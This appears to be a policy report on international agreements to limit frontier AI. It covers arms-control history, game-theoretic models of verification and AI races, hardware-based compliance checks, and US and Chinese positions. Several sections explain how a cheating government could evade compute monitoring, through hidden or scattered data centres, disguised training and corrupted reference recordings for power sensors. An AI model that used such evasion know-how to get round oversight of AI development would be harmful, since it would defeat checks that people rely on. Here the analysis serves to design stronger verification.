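Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human approval, show how slowly governments can move when a few powerful ones are reluctant. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that was designed to grow by adding protocols and has done so. It already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Its members banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had come to depend on them.

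Members decided in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. By 2019 they had agreed on general principles, including human responsibility for the use of such weapons. They failed to go further at the review conference in December 2021 because Russia, the United States and others resisted, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported at the time. They sent the subject back to an expert group.

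The experts eventually agreed on elements of a possible text. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. On 21 November, the convention's members gave the experts two years to draft an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses a softer word than "negotiate" because some delegations objected to that term. The experts will also recommend whether the result should be binding.

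The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate is progress compared with 2021. But during those 13 years militaries bought and used increasingly autonomous drones, so a ban now requires them to give up more than it would have in 2013, which makes it harder to reach.

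Campaigners have long suggested that willing countries should leave the consensus forum and write their own treaty, as some did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. That treaty led many countries to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left it in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. A group of willing countries can write strict rules quickly, but its members may abandon those rules once a neighbour that never accepted them becomes dangerous.

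### When small agreements grew

| Starting point | What followed | Could others detect cheating? | What cheats or outsiders stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATT, 1947 | Much lower tariffs and stronger enforcement | Usually, because exporters noticed | Access to markets |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | A full ban that is not in force | Usually, with instruments abroad | Mostly reputation |
| SALT, 1972 | Deep cuts, then expiry | Mostly, with satellites and later inspectors | The rival's restraint |
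| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | Declarations but no inspections | Rarely | Little, while undetected |
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | A near-total phase-out | Mostly, by measuring the air | Trade, and funding for poorer countries |
| Climate convention, 1992 | Binding targets for some, then voluntary ones | Mostly | Little |

Six cases cannot prove a rule, especially since people mostly remember the successful agreements. But being able to detect cheating was clearly not enough, or the climate agreements would have done better. The agreements that deepened most also gave members a benefit they could lose. In the ozone case, a cheap substitute also reduced the temptation to cheat.

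An AI agreement could copy parts of the Montreal Protocol. A ban on selling AI chips to non-members, which the MIRI draft already contains, would work much like Montreal's trade clause. It would press most countries to join, but would put less pressure on China, which makes some of its own chips. Access to advanced models could be an incentive to join, as the ozone fund was, and a voting rule like Montreal's would let members lower compute thresholds without waiting for dozens of parliaments to ratify the change. These clauses are easy to include in a first agreement but hard to add later, once some members profit from not having them.

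Substitutes are harder to find for powerful AI than they were for CFCs. DuPont could stop making CFCs and sell its customers something else, but no company knows how to provide the profits and military advantages of more powerful AI without building it. Narrow AI systems for medicine or engineering might provide some of the value. Without a better substitute, an AI agreement would need stronger penalties than the Montreal Protocol did.

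A modest AI agreement would also need to grow faster than most earlier agreements did. The ozone agreement went from no limits to a planned phase-out in five years, while the test ban took 33 years to go from a partial ban to a complete one, which has still not entered into force. If Lifland and colleagues are even roughly right that AI could outperform the best human researchers in 2027, a modest agreement signed now would have to grow faster than the ozone agreement did.

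## Can compliance be checked without exposing secrets?

An AI agreement could become strict quickly only if each government could see that its rivals were following the rules already in force. A government could easily show this by letting foreign inspectors look at everything, but governments hardly ever do, because the inspectors would also learn things that could help their own country in a war or an arms race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this transparency–security trade-off is the main obstacle to limiting weapons, and presents a model of when a deal is possible anyway.

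### The model, step by step

Two states are in a dispute, for example over territory. One of them might arm, and the other watches it. Each period goes as follows:

1. The watching state offers the other a share of whatever they are disputing, or else starts a conflict, which could mean a war, sanctions or an arms race.
2. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer.
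3. If it accepts, it can secretly spend money on arming, which may or may not succeed by the next period.
4. The watching state may detect the attempt. If the attempt has succeeded, everybody finds out, because the newly armed state wants a better offer.

Under a deal, the watching state makes more generous offers for as long as it detects no cheating. Suppose first that there are no inspectors, so it has only its satellites and spies. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is then possible if and only if

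δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much the next period matters compared with this one | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that secret arming succeeds in one period | 0.1 or 0.2 |
| τ | Chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded | To find |
| S | What a deal saves the two states together | 2 |
| k | Cost of one period of arming | 0.05 |
| W | What the arming state can expect once it has the new weapon | 14 |
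| V | What it can expect if the deal collapses before then | 6 |

The left side is the expected loss from cheating. S is also the largest reward the watching state can offer for good behaviour, because it would do better without a deal if it paid more. The cheater loses this reward if its arming succeeds, which has probability λ, or if the arming fails and the watching state detects it, which has probability τ(1 − λ). The right side is the expected gain from the new weapon, minus the cost of trying to build it.

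The payoffs in this example are invented. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, a dispute worth 1 per period is worth 20 in total. Suppose that without a deal, an arms race leaves the watching state with 12 and the other with 6. The arms race wastes the remaining 2, which a deal would save.

If λ is 0.1, the right side is 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 − 0.05, or 0.71, and the left side is 0.19 + 1.71τ. Cheating stops being worthwhile once τ reaches about 0.30. If λ is 0.2 and nothing else changes, the right side rises to 1.47, the left side becomes 0.38 + 1.52τ, and τ has to reach about 0.72. Spies who catch half of all attempts would be enough in the first case but not in the second.

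With these payoffs, once λ passes about 0.26, even certain detection isn't enough to sustain the deal, because the cheater too often finishes before the other side can respond. The two states could then sustain it only by checking and responding more often. This is a particular worry for AI, since a secret project that used AI to speed up its own research might succeed within very few periods.

When satellites and spies are not good enough, the arming state can raise τ by admitting inspectors. The second requirement is then that inspections must not give the inspecting state so large an advantage that it would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. Roughly, what the inspecting state could expect from a conflict, plus what the other state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming, must not exceed the total they have to share. With the payoffs above, inspections could safely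 raise the inspecting state's expected conflict payoff from 12 to about 13.25 when λ is 0.1, but only to about 12.45 when λ is 0.2. Faster cheating therefore makes a deal harder because it requires closer inspection and also reduces how much else the inspectors can safely learn.

The model predicts that states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming and took place often enough. This is probably too optimistic, because the model assumes that an honest state never sets off a false alarm and that both sides know all the payoffs. It also assumes that a state responds to any cheating it detects, which American governments did not always do with Japanese warships in the 1930s.

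In this model, refusing to admit inspectors is weak evidence of guilt. Coe and Vaynman show in the appendix that a state without a deal will keep inspectors out even when everybody knows it is arming, because openness would weaken its position in a conflict.

### Palaces, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it hoped to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspections thorough enough to clear Iraq would have shown his enemies how to reach him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

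Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could easily follow its construction even if they missed smaller violations. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because civilian factories and conscripts could switch to military use quickly. Britain objected to inspectors, partly because they would have seen how depleted its stocks of war material were. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

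In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. American officials later realised they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the most sensitive American factories. The 1987 treaty had narrower inspections. American negotiators devised a missile-factory sensor that could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. This kept most of the transparency while removing most of the risk, and AI verification researchers are now trying to do the same.

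Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves, but the arms races involved account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The archives show clearly that officials worried about secrets, but less clearly whether they would have signed without that worry.

### Why AI looks like a hard case

The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded with SALT in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, think changes in how missiles were based mattered more. By the late 1960s, military missiles were going into underground silos while space rockets still stood on open launch pads, so nobody was likely to confuse the two.

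Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. For each one, they asked how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armies and the economy use it. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a closer look will expose more secrets if the technology is widely used.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Few obstacles (long-range missiles since 1970) | Inspections are risky but less necessary (warships) |
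| **Military use hard to recognise** | Inspections are necessary but tolerable (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone" (cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970) |

An enrichment plant can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside to check. They learn little there about tanks or aircraft, because nuclear sites are separate from the rest of the armed forces. Other technologies fall in a "dead zone", where civilian and military uses are also hard to tell apart, but inspections would reveal unrelated military secrets. Governments failed to limit almost all of these technologies. The Biological Weapons Convention is the exception, and it has no inspectors.

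Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Military and civilian systems look the same from the outside, and the code that would tell them apart may also reveal the workings of many other systems. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI, because other states can observe the effects. This approach would suit a ban on AI attacks against hospitals but not a ban on superintelligence, because by the time anyone could observe the effects, it might be too late to respond.

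Their forecast for AI goes beyond their data. The 24 technologies are all weapons or vehicles that carry weapons, and the study leaves out inventions such as electricity that only make weapons better, as much military AI does. Inspection would also be easier if an agreement limited all very large training runs, because inspectors would not need to know which ones were military. Coe and Vaynman note that governments between the world wars could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Such a ban would have been easier to check, but perhaps too costly to accept. A limit on all frontier AI has the same drawback to a smaller degree.

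### What inspectors could check

Two long reports cover most of the options: Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Baker and colleagues divide the job into four claims that a government would have to prove about large-scale AI:

- Its declarations describe the work it really did.
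- That work followed the rules.
- Its known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- It has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A sensible cheat would attack whichever claim was hardest to check, so the whole system is only about as good as its weakest part.

| Check | What it can detect | What it may reveal | How ready it is | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
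| Chip tracking | Missing chips | Who owns chips, and where | Registry and visits soon; secure remote tracking in two years or more | Nobody has a full list of existing chips |
| Searching for data centres | Large hidden sites | Little that spies could not already learn | In use now | Small or disguised sites |
| Security features in chips | The code and data a chip used | Very little, if the security holds | Early versions, probably too weak | Design flaws, or a chipmaker that one side distrusts |
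| Network taps | Traffic that does not match the declared work | A great deal, if recordings leak | Designs | Encryption, or traffic outside the tap's reach |
| Power sensors | Training disguised as other work | Little about the model | Laboratory prototypes | False alarms and faulty reference recordings |
| Re-running samples | False declarations | Models and data, unless both sides trust the site | Needs new secure sites | Small violations and convincing fakes |
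| Inspections | Moved or altered chips, hidden rooms | The site's layout and equipment | Now, with permission | Places inspectors cannot enter |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything staff know | Anything staff know | Soonest | A small or very loyal staff |

### Finding the chips

Both reports rely more on tracking chips than on searching for buildings. New chips are fairly easy to follow, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could count chips at the factory, follow them to a declared data centre, and use cameras and random visits to check that they stay there. Declaring data centres tells a rival where they are, which could help it plan an attack. Baker and colleagues point out that the superpowers accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

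Old chips are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and attributed about 1.1 million more to China and the remaining 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. It had identified the buildings that house just 15 per cent of the total, though it was looking only for the largest sites. Governments could account for many more by ordering owners to declare their chips, but inspectors would still start with a great many chips that nobody had checked.

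Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, mostly by their cooling equipment. That is enough power for about 10,000 H100s, at about a kilowatt each. MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring for any group of more than 16 H100s. A group near that limit would use only about 16 kilowatts, so satellites would not help to find it.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of the detail in them is about monitoring chips already under supervision. They argue that as dangerous projects come to need less computation, the search for hidden chips will fail first. If inspectors can't tell what the chips in a supervised data centre are doing, they can insist on switching them off. That protects secrets very well but leaves the chips unused. The analysis leaves out consumer chips and political resistance, so the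 real difficulties are larger.

### Watching what the chips do

Secrets are most at risk when inspectors check what a chip is computing, because this could expose model weights or algorithms. A rival can use these immediately if they are stolen, so they are much more sensitive than the address of a data centre.

Some AI chips already support confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing the data to each other. A chip could sign a record of the code and data it used, and an inspector's test could return only "pass" or "fail". UK AISI has tried an early version for safety tests with Anthropic. But Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology in 2024. Under an international agreement, the technology would also have to withstand governments that can influence the chip's designer or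 manufacturer, which is much harder than withstanding ordinary hacking.

Owners cannot always repair a flaw in a finished chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million chips in Epoch's estimate would cost about $600 billion.

Separate devices attached to existing chips would avoid much of that expense. One kind is a network tap, which records data as it moves between machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture a cluster's traffic for both sides to check later. But taps that could record everything passing between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the surrounding hardware. Each government would also suspect the other's tap of spying. Baker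 and colleagues suggest using simple, open designs that both sides vet, and having experts take apart random samples.

Power sensors have progressed further. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Kimpson gave a detector examples of permitted work only (a model serving users or an idle chip), and it flagged anything that looked different. It caught at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples of training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

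This is better than the results from detectors that learn from examples of both permitted and forbidden work. Kimpson describes two such detectors, from other 2026 studies, that reached accuracies of 97 and 98 per cent. Their detection rates fell to 48 and 43 per cent against some unfamiliar disguises, although a second test in the first study raised that detector's rate to at least 98 per cent.

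Monitoring a real data centre would be much harder. At Kimpson's rate, 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine many readings before accusing anyone. The test model had only 168 million parameters and ran on a single chip, while developers spread frontier models across thousands. Nobody in the experiment adjusted the disguises to beat this detector. The method also needs an honest recording of permitted work to compare against. Some faulty recordings set off constant alarms, which inspectors would notice. Others made the detector miss training without any sign of trouble, and testing the detector with known training exposed only some of these faults.

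Like the missile sensor of the 1980s, a power sensor checks a narrow claim and reveals little else. It may show that a chip is training a model when its owner said it was serving users. It cannot show whether the model is for cancer research or weapons design, so it suits an agreement that limits the amount of training better than one that bans particular capabilities.

Scher and Thiergart also favor another narrow check, restricting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry answers to users but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in a big training run. Inspectors would need to examine the equipment but not the code. The check would weaken if developers found ways to train with far less communication between groups.

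### Re-running a sample

Suppose a company declares that it trained a model on certain data, and saves snapshots of the model during training. Inspectors pick a few stretches of the training at random, repeat them on other computers, and check whether the results nearly match. They also add up the chip-hours. If the declared work accounts for almost everything the chips could have done, little capacity was left for a secret project.

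The inspectors need the company's model and data to do this. Baker and colleagues describe a site where the inspecting side supplies and guards the computers, while the inspected side guards the building around them and checks everything that leaves. The inspectors can then trust the result, and the company can be fairly sure its model stayed inside. Scher and Thiergart call computers that both sides trust "a tall order".

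Even if the accounts are accurate to within 1 per cent, a company with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 1,000 of them, enough to break the draft treaty's training limit in under two weeks. Baker and colleagues limit their claims to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, for which the method is much more promising.

### Asking the staff

A large project has many people who could report it. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. An agreement could give such people rewards, protection and regular private meetings with inspectors. The two sides could limit leaks by agreeing in advance on which questions inspectors may ask. Intelligence agencies can also recruit sources without the other government's consent, although this is more hostile and harder for third countries to verify.

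A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. For example, if each of 200 employees independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one would. With 20 employees, the chance would fall to 18 per cent. A government that meant to cheat would choose loyal people and watch them closely, so the true chances could be much lower. AI is also taking over more of the engineers' work, which leaves fewer people who could report a violation. Interviews and whistleblowers are the quickest checks to set up, but they may be the first to become less useful.

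### When checks fail together

Several weak checks can together make a strong one. Three independent checks that each have a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation have a 66 per cent chance together. In the earlier example, that is enough when λ is 0.1 but short of the 72 per cent needed when λ is 0.2. A fourth such check would raise the chance to 76 per cent.

The checks have to be independent, though, and many are not. Power sensors, network taps and re-running all work inside data centres that inspectors already know about, so all three would miss a small hidden site, and satellites might too. Adding a fourth device to the known data centres would not help. Only chip tracking, informants and intelligence work are likely to find the site.

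Scattered sites make this worse. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers could link several groups of around 5,000 chips for one large training run, and each site might look unimportant by itself. Tracking chips from the factory still works in this case, and so does whistleblowing, since more sites usually mean more staff.

Algorithms improve every year, so a cheat needs fewer chips to reach the same capability. At the threefold yearly gain assumed in the draft treaty, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 10,000 in about two years, which is roughly the smallest site satellites can reliably find. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that any inspection system can keep a given capability out of reach forever. They think inspectors should watch the most advanced systems closely enough to give everyone else time to prepare defences. Governments could gain more time by limiting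 chip production or research into algorithms.

### What research could change now

Many of the better tools need years of work. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that a secure device to fit beside existing chips would take one to two years to develop and about another year to manufacture and install. Secure new chips would take at least two years to develop, then more than a year to replace most of the chips in use. Those periods begin only once someone funds the work. Two years after those estimates, Kimpson's sensor works on one chip and the gateway device is a schematic.

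In early 2025, Baker and colleagues found that most of the problems on their list were getting little or no attention. They counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of secure devices, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. Even the higher total, $14.1 million, is about 0.01 per cent of the cost of replacing 4 million chips. They recommend starting with pilot projects, then having the best available experts attack the devices, and only then mass-producing them. An AI company could volunteer one of its data centres for a pilot without waiting for a treaty.

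In Coe and Vaynman's terms, useful research raises the chance of detecting violations without increasing what inspectors learn. A trustworthy AI inspector, like the one Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose, might do this, especially if the two sides erased its memory after each visit. A neutral body could also carry out inspections and report only whether a state had complied. The UN teams in Iraq were supposed to be neutral too, so a new body would need much better protection from spies.

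Researchers also have to decide how much to publish. Rival governments are unlikely to trust a device whose design they cannot study, but a full description may help a cheater defeat it. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some checks and keeping others confidential.

Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace missing technology, so a government willing to admit inspectors and cameras could start checking compliance now, without waiting for more research. It would give away more secrets than it might have to in a few years. But if it waits, there will be more untracked chips, and a secret project will need fewer chips. A registry of new chips is therefore worth starting early. Scher and Thiergart think it could be ready in less than a year, and it reveals much less than an inspection of what the chips are doing.

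## Would the United States and China accept limits?

Inspectors are useful only if governments want limits for them to check. People who study Washington and Beijing disagree about whether the two governments want limits. Neither has so far accepted a binding limit on frontier AI, but three different claims fit that fact, which makes them easy to confuse.

| Claim | How a government would behave | What could change its behaviour |
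|---|---|---|
| Leaders don't want limits | It would reject even an equal offer whose terms it could check | A new leader, or very different circumstances |
| Leaders want limits only if the rival accepts them too | It would refuse to slow down alone, but would say what terms it could accept and help to develop ways of checking them | A credible offer and good verification |
| Leaders could change their minds | Its position would shift after accidents, new evidence or pressure at home | Information and politics |

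Different claims may be true of the two governments, and a leader may want no limits today but could change his mind. The claims are still worth separating, because better verification would not persuade a government that would refuse even a perfectly verified deal.

### A race in which nobody wants a disaster

Racing is poor evidence that developers don't care about danger. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that all want to avoid a disaster and still take large risks.

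Each team has a random capability between 0 and a number called μ. The team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance that this AI works as intended equals the winner's level of safety, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster. When μ is low, winning depends more on cutting safety than on capability.

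A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a safe rival is worth e to it. Since every team chooses the same safety level s, the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team would have won anyway in one of every n races, where n is the number of teams, and in those races it has made a disaster more likely. That costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

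s = μ/(e × n)

All the results here use a μ of 1.5. With two teams and maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. The other results below come from the formulas for teams that know more.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
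| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can see when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes chances to make up for it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points to similar behaviour. If every team's capability is public, the strongest team's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the enmity between teams. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.5, while a lead of 1 lets the team take every precaution.

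Adding teams usually increases the risk. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because a larger field is then less likely to have a weak and reckless winner. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, for both numbers of teams. Even low enmity can lead to a dangerous choice. An official with an e of 0.2 would accept up to a 20 per cent chance of disaster to stop a perfectly safe rival from winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The model leaves out leaders who would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

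### How well the model fits AI today

The assumption about competition fits fairly well. Several companies are close to the frontier, and they have commercial reasons to hurry even when their governments don't, so a deal between two governments wouldn't by itself leave only two teams. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises research by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, which finds that splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed.

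The assumption of complete ignorance doesn't fit the current situation well. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was nearly right in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test results for the models they release but often keep their newest ones secret, so the real situation lies somewhere between the last two columns of the table, and nobody can restore the ignorance that makes the first column safer.

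The teams also choose their safety level once, with no chance to respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, companies keep adjusting their speed, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The two results are compatible, because publishing everyone's progress may make a race more dangerous if nobody has agreed to slow down, but can support an agreement by showing each side that the other is keeping it.

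Two of the model's other assumptions are doubtful. The first is that teams know exactly how much safety they are giving up, whereas a real company might believe its system is 95 per cent safe when the true figure is 60 per cent. The second is that the first team to finish wins everything, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute.

If they are right that racing is in nobody's interest, leaders may be open to persuasion. But making leaders more afraid might not be enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players who race however large the shared catastrophe would be. A player who expects the rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway can't escape the catastrophe by waiting, so its size doesn't affect the decision. Leaders with that expectation would need evidence that the rival will wait, as well as evidence that AI is dangerous.

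### What the two governments have said

The American position on international rules has hardly changed. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. A year later, after meeting Xi in Washington, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports that he has also called warnings of catastrophe a "hoax".

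Xi has sounded much more willing. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025, he promoted a world AI organisation that could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. At the White House in September 2026, he said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, but he didn't propose a limit on how capable AI systems could become.

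In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it, though he also said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)). In his separate meeting with Trump, Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from the same day in which Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. Trump's remarks are consistent if he meant regulations that each country writes for itself.

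The agreement on military AI that Bessent described the next day goes slightly further but leaves the difficult details unsettled. Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a human would have to confirm every strike or only approve the whole operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

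In November 2024, Xi and President Biden set a precedent by agreeing that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. American policy already required this, so Washington gave up very little by agreeing. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported in May 2026 that little further cooperation had followed.

### Why actions are better evidence

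Leaders have reasons to misstate what they want. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that a government that seems eager for arms control invites its rival to demand concessions elsewhere. Even with a hotline, the more the Americans stress its importance, the more China can show its resolve by not answering. Leaders might therefore deny any interest in mutual limits they would accept. They may also call for limits they have no intention of accepting, to embarrass a rival.

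Another reason Xi's statements are weak evidence is that China has little to lose by recommending restraint while it trails. A mutual slowdown would take away the leader's advantage and keep the follower from falling further behind. China's preference might change if it took the lead.

A government's action is more informative when the government itself gives something up. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. American suppliers lose some business, but the rules restrain China's developers, not American ones. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

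Six American AI companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that they have until 31 December 2026 to hire an outside auditor and until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their internal controls. But a company could meet every deadline without slowing its AI development.

China's domestic rules are stricter. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to assess the security of influential services and register their algorithms with the authorities. These requirements are a real burden and show that Beijing can restrain its companies. However, the rules are partly about political content, and they exempt systems that aren't offered to the public, so a company could train a very dangerous model and use it internally without triggering them.

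In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported. The draft exempts technology already released as open source. Like the American chip rules, it controls what foreigners can obtain without restricting what domestic developers can build.

Neither government has limited its own frontier development. This doesn't show that either would refuse a deal, because a government willing to accept mutual limits still wouldn't slow down alone. Neither has published terms it would accept, which is stronger evidence of unwillingness. Publishing terms would carry some diplomatic risk, as Weisiger explains, but it wouldn't delay any training runs. On present evidence, the American government looks close to refusing international limits outright, while China's position is untested.

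### What the public wants

The American public is more cautious about AI than its government. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent of American adults said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. But a Gallup survey that year found that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep safety rules even if that meant developing AI more slowly.

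In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country as a whole. The answers also don't show whether people would accept limits, because someone can like translation software and still fear superintelligence. Since Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, public opinion there probably matters less than the views of officials and scientists.

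American opinion is more likely to change policy, but it may not help secure a deal with China. An analyst told CNA for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that the Democrats' victory in November makes it harder for Trump to deliver what he promises Beijing. Voters who want AI companies restrained may also punish a president who seems to trust Xi.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments faced a similar choice in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union was trying to catch up, and both said they favoured international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines why the two countries failed to agree.

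That March, consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer drafted the Acheson–Lilienthal plan for the US government. A UN authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. It would spread these plants among several countries so that no state would hold most of them if the system collapsed. Enforcement would rely on openness and cooperation more than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

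President Truman then appointed the financier Bernard Baruch as negotiator, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch made the plan harsher and presented it to the UN in June. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with his own plan five days later.

| | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet nuclear resources | A complete ban on nuclear weapons |
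| American bombs | The United States gives them up at the end | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Dangerous plants | An international authority runs them | States keep them |
| Punishment for cheating | Swift and certain, possibly by nuclear attack | Whatever each country's own law provides |
| Security Council veto | Removed for nuclear matters | Kept |

Each side asked the other to give up its advantage first. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its research and of its uranium supplies. He said the Baruch Plan required it to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. In December ten countries voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

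The Soviet leader Joseph Stalin fits the claim that some leaders don't want limits. After August 1945, he was committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Baruch and his advisers wanted only a deal that required no substantial American compromise. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

But Secretary of State James Byrnes did change his mind. He had expected the atomic bomb to give him leverage over Moscow. When he found that it didn't, he accepted a more cooperative plan in late 1945, although his support later weakened.

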